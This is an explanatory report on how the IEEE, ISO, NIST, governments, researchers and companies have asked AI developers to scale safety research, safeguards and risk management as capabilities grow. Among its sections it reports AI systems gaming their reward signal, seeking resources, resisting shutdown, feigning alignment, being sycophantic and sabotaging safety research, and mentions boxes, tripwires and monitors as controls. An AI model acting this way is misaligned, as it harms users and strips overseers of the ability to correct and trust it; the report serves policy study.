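# What standards and voluntary guidance ask of AI developers as capabilities grow

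## What the IEEE asked of AI developers, and what kinds of document state such duties

In December 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with over 400,000 members that also publishes technical standards, released a draft on the ethics of artificial intelligence called *Ethically Aligned Design*. In it, a committee advised AI research teams to be ready to put "significantly more effort into AI safety research as capabilities grow". Since then governments, standards bodies, groups of researchers and AI companies have also published documents saying that developers should do more safety work as their systems become more capable. Some want more research, others want stronger protections around each model or better risk management, and they disagree about when a developer should stop. A company can ignore some of these documents without consequence,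 while others are backed by law.

The IEEE sentence comes from the fourth of the draft's eight chapters, which covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning systems with broad, roughly human-level ability, and superintelligence, which would go well beyond that. "AI safety research" here means research into how to make AI systems safe. Over one hundred people contributed to the draft, which the IEEE labelled "for public discussion", with comments due by March 2017.

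### Why effort should rise with capability

The committee used "more capable" to mean able to optimise more complex objective functions, with greater autonomy, in a wider range of domains. An objective function is the quantity that designers set a system to maximise, such as points in a game. Problems arise when the function leaves out something the designers care about. The committee took examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei and colleagues had published earlier in 2016. A system might earn a higher score by tampering with the signal that reports the score than by doing its task. It might also behave well in training but badly in different conditions, or cause damage while trying out actions to learn what they do.

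The committee also included an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. A sufficiently capable system is therefore likely to seek resources and try to keep itself running, unless its objective discourages both. All of these problems exist in weak systems too, but a weak system that games its score wastes some computing time, while a strong and autonomous one could do serious harm the same way. The committee concluded that safety work has to increase along with capability.

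The committee's other reason was that safety is hard to add late. Its example is the C programming language, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special "null" character instead of storing the text's length in front of it. This saved memory and looked elegant, but a program copying such text keeps going until it meets the marker. If the text is longer than the space set aside for it, and the programmer has forgotten to check, the copy runs on into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can plant instructions. Decades later, in 2016, the committee still counted this problem, called a buffer overflow, among the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability.

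The analogy is good evidence that early design choices can last, but it is a weaker guide to what an AI team should do. The designers of C had a safer option, whereas AI developers in 2016 did not know which methods would produce systems that were easy to align with their operators' interests. The committee partly conceded this. It described a range from perfectly rational and understandable systems to systems produced by "pure brute force", and compared the latter to the brain, which natural selection built by trial and error and which nobody could easily re-engineer to be trustworthy. It expected real systems to fall in between, and counted gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks, among the trial-and-error methods they would use. Its advice to choose a method that leads to easily aligned systems therefore depends on research to identify such methods,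 which is perhaps the best argument for the sentence about effort.

### What else the committee asked for

The committee set all AI research teams five goals. First, they should contribute to research on named safety problems, including those in the Amodei paper. Second, they should make systems transparent so that operators can follow the reasoning, and they should understand how a system works well enough to be sure that it will avoid the failures described above. Third, they should build secure environments for developing and testing potentially unsafe systems. Fourth, they should ensure that systems "fail gracefully" when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar conditions or a sudden jump in their own capability. Fifth, they should keep systems corrigible, meaning that the systems accept shutdown and modification by their operators and help with these when they are difficult.

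The goals reflected the committee's preference for systems that are "safe by design", meaning that the extra precautions would turn out to be unnecessary if everything went to plan. A system does not qualify if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and fails to do so only because its designers have restricted its actions. The committee still wanted such restrictions, along with monitors, tripwires and sealed-off "boxes", but as fail-safes rather than the first line of defence.

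The committee also wanted someone other than the researchers to monitor the work, because cognitive biases may make researchers too optimistic about their own projects. It said organisations should set up review boards of impartial experts for any project that aims at very capable and autonomous systems, and should involve the boards from the start. In the chapter's most concrete proposal, boards and researchers would agree in advance on which events trigger a special review, such as a system dramatically outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly, or showing a failure of corrigibility. Companies later built a form of this idea into their own policies, though the committee asked only for a review and did not require anyone to stop.

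The committee also asked for open exchange of safety research between institutions and countries, though it accepted that the case for openness is less clear for other results. It said researchers who think their laboratory has fallen behind the best safety practice should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retribution.

The sentence about effort is less specific than the review-board proposal. The committee did not specify a unit (money, staff, computing time), a starting level or a rate. Suppose a laboratory grows from 100 researchers, 10 of them on safety, to 1,000, with 50 on safety. Its safety staff has risen fivefold, but their share of all researchers has halved. The laboratory and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether it had followed the IEEE's advice. Later calls for a fixed share, such as one third of research spending, remove that ambiguity.

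### What became of the sentence

The IEEE received over two hundred pages of comments on version 1, and at least one company publicly objected to the whole approach. In *Artificial General Intelligence Inc's Response to IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design* (2017), AGI Inc.'s research team asked for fewer limits on AGI research and for oversight of particular products instead of "umbrella policies". The team wrote that no publicly known AGI system could endanger anyone in the foreseeable future. This does not answer the committee's argument, which was about future systems and the drawbacks of waiting for them. The preference for judging products one by one is more substantial, and it recurs in later disputes over whether duties should attach to research or only to what a company releases.

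Version 2, released in December 2017, narrowed the committee's concern. The 2016 version described a danger that rises as AI systems in general become more capable. The IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2 says the danger rises "as systems approach and surpass AGI", and only "according to some theories". The duty therefore fell on teams developing AGI rather than on AI research teams at large. The chapter title now referred to "alleged" AGI. A disclaimer stated that the recommendations were the informed opinions of committee members and did not represent the views of the IEEE. They were still "candidate" recommendations. The organisers planned a vote to turn them into full recommendations for the final version, though even those would not be official IEEE positions.

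Two people who commented publicly on version 2 doubted that developers would follow such advice unless somebody made them, though neither disputed its content. In the IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, the engineer Emil Vlad discussed a recommendation that seems, from the page he cited, to be the AGI chapter's advice to invest in safety early. He thought it right in theory, but wrote that companies often neglect such work even on existing automated systems. He said this is usually because managers under pressure from customers and competitors are short of time and money, and seldom because engineers object. He proposed using legal and economic measures to make companies bear the cost of the accidents they cause. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, listed banking, car making, pharmaceuticals and tobacco as industries where self-regulation had failed, and asked the IEEE to recommend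 independent checks.

The final version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the IEEE calls the first edition, came out in 2019 without the AGI chapter. In the acknowledgements, the editors explained that they had left out the chapters on autonomous weapons, extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) and AGI "for timing reasons". They thanked Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, who led the AGI committee, and said the three chapters might appear later, in that book or elsewhere, once they had passed review. The word "alleged" in version 2 may mean that some people at the IEEE were sceptical of the subject, but the editors gave no reason other than timing.

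Neither the AGI chapter nor the sentence seems to have appeared since. IEEE SA, the association's standards arm, did set up a programme to continue the work of the extended-reality chapter, and it has produced several white papers. The wider initiative also led to a family of standards projects, numbered from P7000 upwards. Eleven were under way by the end of 2017, on subjects such as transparency, data privacy and algorithmic bias. None has safety research in its title. The closest to the AGI chapter is P7009, on fail-safe design, which the committee had wanted developers to treat as a secondary layer of protection.

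More recent IEEE work has taken a different approach to advanced AI. In September 2023 IEEE SA approved P3395, a project to develop the *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*. Its stated scope includes malicious use, an "AI race" and "rogue AI's", concerns that the 2016 committee would have recognised. The ethics initiative has also restarted. Its plans, described in IEEE SA's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, include a "Safety First Principle" and a report on building safety into generative models from the outset, which takes up the 2016 point about retrofitting. The plans do not mention AGI or research effort that rises with capability.

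### The kinds of document

The sentence was therefore guidance for the short time it existed, meaning a published recommendation that binds nobody. Four other kinds of document also state duties for AI developers, and a reader who confuses them will easily mistake a suggestion for a rule.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | Committees of a standards body, through a consensus procedure | Nothing, unless a law, a contract or a certificate depends on it |
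| Guidance | Standards bodies, government agencies, groups of experts | Nothing |
| Voluntary commitment | Named companies, usually together with a government | Public criticism |
| Safety framework | The company itself | Public criticism, or a penalty where a law requires the company to keep to it |
| Law | Legislatures, with detail from regulators | Fines, orders, loss of access to a market |

A formal standard takes a long time to make. At the IEEE, the standards board first authorises a project, which gets a "P" before its number. A working group then writes a draft, and a wider group votes on it. The board can adopt the text only if at least three quarters of that group return a ballot and three quarters of those voting approve. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), national standards bodies cast the votes.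 The IEEE board has authorised P3395, and the working group has published a white paper, *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024), to inform the drafting. The IEEE still lists the standard as in development.

In a formal standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it can depart from and still conform. The 2016 sentence would have been only a recommendation even in a formal standard, because the committee wrote that teams "should be prepared" to make more effort. Asking teams to be prepared to make an effort is also weaker than asking them to make it.

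The convention that "shall" marks a requirement does not hold outside formal standards. Nearly all of the eight general principles in the 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* use the word; for example, those who create AI systems "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks". Yet IEEE offered the whole book as guidance for governments, businesses and the public to consider. The publisher's name doesn't reliably show whether a document sets requirements either. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Beneficial AI systems* (2025), on AI that benefits society, has the same kind of number and cover as ISO and IEC standards, but it is a Technical Report, which informs readers and sets no requirements.

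In certification, an independent firm checks an organisation against each requirement, or "shall" clause, of a standard and issues a certificate if it finds proof that the organisation meets them all. ISO does not certify organisations itself. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers the organisation's procedures, not the safety of any particular model. An auditor could have certified a laboratory against the IEEE's sentence only if someone had first rewritten it as a requirement with a quantity in it, such as a minimum share of research staff and a rule for raising that share.

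Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks are newer and come mostly from the companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. In July 2023, seven companies made safety promises to the White House. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks, which are their own policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. Several had already published theirs. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add protections or stop.

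The boundaries between these kinds of document can shift. A law California passed in 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives legal force to a text the company writes itself. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a company meets certain legal requirements if it follows a formal standard that the European Commission has recognised for that purpose. Vlad and Nippoldt had asked for roughly this kind of backing in their comments to the IEEE.

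### Research, safeguards and evidence

In any kind of document, a duty that grows with capability has to specify what should increase, and authors have chosen at least three things. One is research effort, meaning the people, money and computing power used to find out how to make systems safe. Research produces knowledge, which may come too late for the model a company is about to release. The research may also fail altogether, but when it succeeds, other developers can often use the result.

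Safeguards are protections that a developer applies to a particular model. Examples include filters that block requests for help with a weapon, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers can add them using only known techniques. Much of the IEEE's current work concerns safeguards. P3395 has "safeguards" in its title, and a second unfinished project, IEEE SA's *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, covers procedures for users in crisis and ways to keep chat applications within set bounds.

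The evidence of safety that a developer must produce can also grow with a model's capabilities. A few routine tests may be enough for a weak model, but a regulator, an auditor or the company's own board might demand much stronger proof that a more capable model's residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is acceptably low.

A developer can increase its safety research, its safeguards, or the evidence of safety it gives outsiders without increasing the other two. For example, a company might double its safety research staff but release its next model behind the same filter as the last, or it might add new filters but fund no research. It could do either without showing an outsider that the model is safe. The three still depend on one another. When nobody knows how to build a safeguard that works, or how to test whether a system behaves the same way when unobserved, a demand for more safeguards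 or more evidence is in effect a demand for research.

The 2016 committee asked teams to do safety research, build in fail-safes, and understand a system well enough to be sure it would avoid the known failures, even after a rapid gain in capability or a move from a small test environment to the wider world. This last request set a very high standard of evidence, and developers had no method for meeting it. Research was the only one of the three that the committee explicitly said should increase with capability. Under the general principles in the 2019 edition, developers should still provide evidence that a system is effective and fit for its purpose, and guard against misuse. The principles contain no duty to do safety research, and they apply equally to simple and powerful systems.

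## The view that safety research must grow with capability

The IEEE dropped its 2016 call for more safety research, but others have since argued for it in more detail. One of the fullest versions comes from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company intends to avoid "severe harm", meaning incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity, and explains why research has to begin before anyone has clear evidence of danger.

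### Why research has to start early

For most risks, Shah and colleagues prefer to address problems as they appear. A developer releases a technology in stages, looks for problems through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find flaws, and then adds protections against the problems found. They warn that premature rules can reduce benefits without a comparable reduction in harm. They give the example of airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains with no loss of safety.

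Waiting for an incident before acting fails when the first incident would be a catastrophe. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis because a test could have caused the disaster. An AI developer facing harm on that scale has to prepare protections before it has clear evidence that any model could cause the harm. But protections prepared this early may turn out to be unworkable or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this trade-off the "evidence dilemma", a term from the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that Yoshua Bengio chaired.

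They deal with the dilemma by sorting risks. If they can foresee how a dangerous capability would arise, they start research on protections now. Otherwise they wait, because protections are much easier to design once people know how the capability will arise. Waiting is safe only if there is some warning, so they assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort rise gradually. Their second condition is that "we accelerate safety and security research in parallel". By this reasoning, a laboratory can justify postponing the harder problems only if its safety research keeps advancing.

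Developers may still have little warning, however. Shah and colleagues expect progress to be smooth relative to inputs such as computing power, rather than to time. They find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, in which case developers could pass through several levels of capability in the time one takes now. A two-year safety project would then finish several models late. They propose using AI for safety research as well. In the near term, they expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates, because both involve tasks such as implementing experiments and creating datasets. They say the longer term is hard to predict, and that safety may need extra investment if AI helps capabilities research more.

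Long lead times alone are only a reason to start safety research early. A better reason to keep increasing the effort is that developers train models partly by judging their outputs, which gets harder the further a model's abilities exceed the judge's. A person can check a summary of an article but would struggle to say whether a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was good. Shah and colleagues hope to extend human judgement with help from AI, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. In 2025 they presented this as a line of research with many open problems.

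Shah and colleagues also acknowledged that removing a dangerous capability from a trained model had proved difficult, and that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could not yet show whether a model was only pretending to be aligned. They thought that the simplest argument for the safety of the models of the time, that the models were too weak to cause severe harm, might soon stop applying. In that case, the next model may need a safeguard that does not exist yet, which even a willing developer could not install. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by a large group of researchers, makes a related point, attributing the field's "lack of stable scientific consensus" to the pace of technical change.

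Google DeepMind has an interest in this argument, since a company that can manage danger by doing safety research alongside development has less reason to stop building. The argument shows that a developer who waits for proof of severe danger before starting this research will probably start too late, but it does not show that the research will succeed in time.

### What the documents ask for

Most of the voluntary documents that mention safety research ask for it only in general terms. Two tie effort to risk, and only the UK government's document ties it to capability, though weakly.

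The oldest of these texts is the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that researchers agreed at a conference in California in January 2017. A resolution on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, quotes them all. Under principle 21, the risks of AI must be subject to "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths would deserve as much effort as the certain loss of a thousand lives. This duty grows with risk, which often rises with capability but need not. A powerful model that a company keeps locked away may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download. "Mitigation" also includes safeguards, not only research. Principle 2 asks those who invest in AI to also fund "research on ensuring its beneficial use", which ties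 safety research to spending on AI but sets no proportion.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published in October 2023, uses similar language. It calls on developers to follow eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". Under the first, developers should "endeavor to advance research and investment" on subjects including security, interpretability and robustness against misuse. The eighth begins "Prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks" and also asks for investment in effective mitigation measures. The eighth is so broad that research on privacy, intellectual property, misinformation or the protection of children would count towards it, so a developer could point to plenty of relevant work without having studied how to control its most capable models.

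The closest match to the IEEE's sentence is in the UK government's 2023 guide to good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Officials expected risks to increase with capabilities and concluded that "active increases in investment in safety, security, and monitoring may be valuable", which is a mild suggestion even for guidance. The passage is in a section on misuse, among advice about filters and user checks, so the officials probably meant safeguards more than research.

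The guide's separate section on research lists ten subjects, from interpretability to cybersecurity, but does not specify how much research to do or how fast it should grow. The officials did apply the point about lead times to defensive tools, such as those for identifying AI-generated child abuse material. They wrote that the larger the risk, the more important it is to prepare such tools before a system's release, and that a company may need to delay the release until they are ready.

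Companies' own promises have been vaguer. Those that signed up to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) committed to "advancing ongoing research in AI safety", including interpretability and robustness against misuse. Their seventh commitment was to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" and, "generally", to advance safety research. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the models already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies promised to test such models before major public releases. The research promises are not about particular models and do not increase as models improve, so a company that paid for a single interpretability project could say that it was advancing research.

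In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). The last of the six commitments is to "vigorously advance frontier safety and security research". "Vigorously" suggests effort but doesn't specify how much. "Frontier" seems to refer to new kinds of application, such as AI agents and robots, rather than to models above a certain level of ability. The signatories also promised to share their findings with the public.

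Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared this text with the promises that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul that May. He found strong similarities, including a shared concern with basic research on the risks of large models. He also noted that China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and that an earlier industry pledge had laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Chinese research clause could therefore become legally binding, although a regulator would have to define "vigorously".

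Researchers have given more attention to what developers should study than to how much they should spend. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries took part in a conference that contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It combines earlier proposals from companies, governments and academics to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". A developer could use this research agenda to decide how to spend a larger safety budget, but it does not oblige anyone to enlarge their budget. Contributors to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), include staff of the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese laboratory.

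OpenAI has gone further than most in arguing that the more powerful the technology becomes, "the stronger the surrounding safeguards must become". That statement is about safeguards rather than safety research.

### Putting a number on it

The best-known attempt to specify how much safety research should be done came out of the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in October 2023. Four scientists convened it: Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award for computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR AI, a research organisation that helped run the event, said in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that its purpose was to build a shared understanding of the risks.

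In their statement, IDAIS (2023) participants wrote that adequate safety would need "immense research progress". They called on leading developers to commit at least "one third of their AI R&D" spending to safety. The text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from Russell's research centre CHAI, also asks governments to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

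Bengio and colleagues repeated the figure in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. Yao, Russell and Zhang were among the co-authors, so this was the same proposal from an overlapping group, not an independent estimate. The scientists did not derive the fraction from an estimate of how much work the open problems would take. It is best read as a judgement that spending on safety should be of a similar order to spending on capabilities.

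At a later IDAIS meeting, held in Venice in 2024, participants again called for more safety funding, as well as research into ways to verify the safety claims of developers and states, Tsinghua University reported. The fifth meeting was in 2026, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). One third is still the benchmark for other proposals.

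The table shows how much the share spent on safety matters by comparing two hypothetical developers, one that always spends 5% of its R&D budget on safety and one that always spends a third. Each developer's R&D budget starts at 100 units and grows 2.5-fold a year for three years.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total R&D | 100 | 250 | 625 | about 1,560 |
| Safety research at 5% | 5 | 12.5 | 31 | 78 |
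| Safety research at one third | 33 | 83 | 208 | about 520 |

Each developer spends more than fifteen times as much on safety research at the end as at the start, so both could say they had made "significantly more effort", as the IEEE committee advised. But the first still spends 19 units on other R&D for every unit of safety research, while the second spends two.

A fixed share ties safety funding to R&D spending, but capability can rise without more spending. If a better training method makes a model far more capable on the same budget, a one-third rule requires no additional safety spending. Yet if chip prices double and raise the R&D budget, the rule requires more safety spending even though no model has improved. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as AI R&D, particularly whether it includes the computing power used to train a commercial model, which can cost more than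 the researchers.

Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, urged a rebalancing of AI investment towards safety research in 2024, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. His laboratory also promotes an "AI-45° Law", the subject of Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). The name refers to the diagonal that development should follow on a graph of safety against capability. Because the rule concerns results, a developer could not satisfy it by spending money ineffectively. But it requires measuring safety separately from capability, which has proved difficult.

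### What counts as safety research

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the common benchmarks researchers use to score models on safety measure anything other than general ability. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, refers to work that improves capability but passes for safety research.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score. They collected the results of a few dozen language models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. Among models trained for chat, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between them.

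They then ranked the same models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. All safety scores were set so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Some of the results for chat models follow.

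| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (researchers use it to study the supervision of AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
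| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A developer can raise its score on these just by training a larger model, and then report progress on safety. For example, according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind presented results on one part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. That part has a correlation of 76.8% with capability, and the test's creators included it only for comparison with the part that measures bias.

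Calibration shows how the confusion can arise from a formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

For a yes-or-no outcome, the refinement term of the Brier score is the chance of being right multiplied by the chance of being wrong. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Neither has any calibration error, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second model's lower score makes it look much better calibrated, when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy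 had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score but only 20.1% with calibration error alone.

These findings create a serious problem for a spending quota. In the example above, the developer with a 5% share could reach one third in the final year by relabelling about 440 units of existing work on accuracy and instruction-following as safety research. The official lists would make this easy to defend, since the UK's ten subjects include reducing hallucinations, which also makes a product more useful. Ren and colleagues already saw companies relabelling work for public relations and researchers doing it to win grants, and a quota would give both more reason to do so. Ren and colleagues propose that research goals count as AI safety only if they are measurably separate from general capability, and want new safety benchmarks to be published with their correlation with general capability.

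The study is limited as a test of research because it compares different models, while a researcher usually wants to know whether a new method improves a given model. A method could make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though more capable models tend to be more truthful. Ren and colleagues replied to this objection that researchers can easily ignore a norm of holding the model constant or using measures that control for capability. For example, early research on how well models cope with corrupted inputs proposed such measures, but later research gradually stopped using them. This is a fair warning about headline scores, but it doesn't make the underlying research worthless.

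The sharpest disagreement is over how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues regard much of this work as relabelled capabilities research, because its usual test sets mostly measure question-answering. Shah and colleagues make it central to their defence against misaligned models. Both can be right. Researchers can use hard questions to study whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model, but the strong model's own score on those questions doesn't measure supervision. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, although the White House and UK texts both include explicit requests for it.

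The study's negative results are probably the most important ones for the view that safety research must grow. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon. Making models larger will not fix these problems by itself, and will make them worse if the pattern continues. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should concentrate on problems that persist or worsen as models grow and leave the rest to ordinary progress. Their conclusion supports more work on some problems, and perhaps less on others that companies now count as safety.

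### Whether money is the bottleneck

A larger budget helps only if the research is short of money. The UK government listed computing power, data, talent and technical know-how as resources that frontier developers can use to reduce risk. It also described these companies as gatekeepers to information that outside researchers need. A grant can pay for an academic's time, but the academic may still need the company's permission to study a leading model. Developers could fix part of this at little cost by giving more researchers access. Computing power is easier for a developer to promise. OpenAI, for example, defined its 2023 pledge as 20% of its computing resources, according to TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*.

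Skilled researchers are hard to add quickly. If the developer in the example raised safety's share of spending from 5% to one third over the three years, its safety spending would have to grow from 5 units to about 520, or roughly 4.7-fold every year. Few research fields could train good supervisors at that pace, and some of the money would probably go to weak projects or to existing work relabelled as safety. A gradual rise on a published schedule would be easier to absorb, though it would leave less time for slow research to pay off before more capable models arrive.

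Some safety research takes years regardless of budget, so a developer that increases this work only after its models become dangerous cannot make up the lost time by spending more. Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that developers could quickly add to current systems, because they think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They also recommend investing in longer-term work, such as the theory of how deep learning works and mathematical methods for proving that software behaves as intended.

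AI systems that do research could ease the shortage of researchers, which would make money for computing power matter more. But Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could sabotage the research it does, and that people may find novel work hard to verify. A developer that automates its safety research therefore still needs enough human experts, or systems it already has good reason to trust, to check the results.

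## The view that a sound risk management process is enough

Most formal standards on AI don't require developers to do safety research, or to do more of anything as models improve. They use an approach that ISO already used for quality, information security and environmental management, in which an organisation sets up a repeatable process for finding its risks, deciding what to do about them and checking the results. On this view, a separate rule about capability is unnecessary, because if a new model brings larger risks, the process should reveal them, and the organisation then has to do more work to bring them back to a level it accepts.

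### Why standards bodies prefer a process

A standards committee has to write one text for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, a bank that builds a credit model and a laboratory that trains frontier models. The same list of safeguards wouldn't suit all three, but the committee can require each to assess its own risks. A standard written this way can also be used in different countries. National bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changing it, as in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024) and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024).

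An auditor can also check a process by finding out whether a laboratory assessed the risks of a model before releasing it, who signed the assessment, and whether anyone carried out the actions it listed. People will rarely dispute the answers, but they may disagree about whether a laboratory has made "significantly more effort", as the IEEE committee wanted in 2016.

Perhaps the best argument for this view is that a process doesn't require a forecast of capabilities. Anyone writing a rule that applies at a set level of capability must guess years ahead which capabilities will be dangerous and how to measure them. Under a process standard, the people who have the model in front of them answer those questions. This matters when a standard takes years to write and the models change several times before it is published.

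### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that follows it first chooses a scope, meaning the parts of its business and the AI systems that the rules will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation also sets risk criteria, its own rules for telling acceptable from unacceptable risks.

Risk assessment comes next. According to Schellman, an American audit firm that certifies companies against the standard, the organisation must estimate how likely each risk is and how it could affect the organisation itself, individuals and society, then compare the result with its criteria. The method must be consistent enough that a second assessment could be compared with the first.

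In risk treatment, the organisation decides what to do about risks that exceed its criteria. It can usually reduce a risk, avoid it by not building or releasing the system, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it. It checks its chosen controls against the 38 listed in an annex, which cover matters such as data quality, documentation and incident reporting, and must justify leaving any out. Managers then approve the treatment plan and formally accept the residual risk.

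ISO's general definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. A company that considered only those might rank a lost contract above an injury to a stranger. A separate impact assessment makes the company also consider how a system could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse, and the findings feed back into the risk assessment.

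The organisation then audits itself at planned intervals, and senior managers review the results. If something has gone wrong, staff must find the cause and correct it. The organisation must also continually improve its system for managing AI, but this does not require it to make each model safer than the last.

No clause requires safety research or refers to growing capability. The closest requirement is to repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. ISO QSL (2026), a consultancy, advises clients to repeat them before deploying a new system and when updating a model or dataset. An informative (non-binding) annex lists the level of automation and a lack of transparency among possible sources of risk.

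Risk treatment can still lead a developer to fund research. A developer that finds a serious risk but no control that works could pay researchers to look for one and withhold the model while they look. An auditor should be satisfied with this. But the developer could also accept the risk, if its risk criteria allow, without spending anything on research.

### The guidance from ISO and NIST

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives more detailed advice on managing AI risk. It is guidance, and ISO says that its application "can be customized to any organization and its context". According to the AI Standards Hub, a British project that tracks such documents, it copies the clause structure of ISO 31000, ISO's general text on risk management, and adds advice about AI where judged necessary. The additions include sources of risk and a table linking risk management to the stages of an AI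 system's life. An organisation that already manages its financial or safety risks under ISO 31000 can therefore add AI to the same process. The guidance doesn't call for safety research, or for more effort as capabilities grow.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. This is also voluntary. It sorts the work into four functions:

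- Govern: assign responsibility and set policies, including how much risk the organisation will tolerate.
- Map: work out what a system is for, who could be affected and what might go wrong.
- Measure: test and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat first, act on them, and respond to incidents.

NIST says more openly than ISO that effort should follow risk. It calls for the "most thorough risk management process" for the risks an organisation ranks highest. One outcome under Measure is that tests show a system to be safe before deployment, with residual risk no higher than the organisation's tolerance. Another is that organisations consider ways to track risks that existing techniques cannot measure well. Here NIST comes close to admitting that research is needed, but it leaves that research to others.

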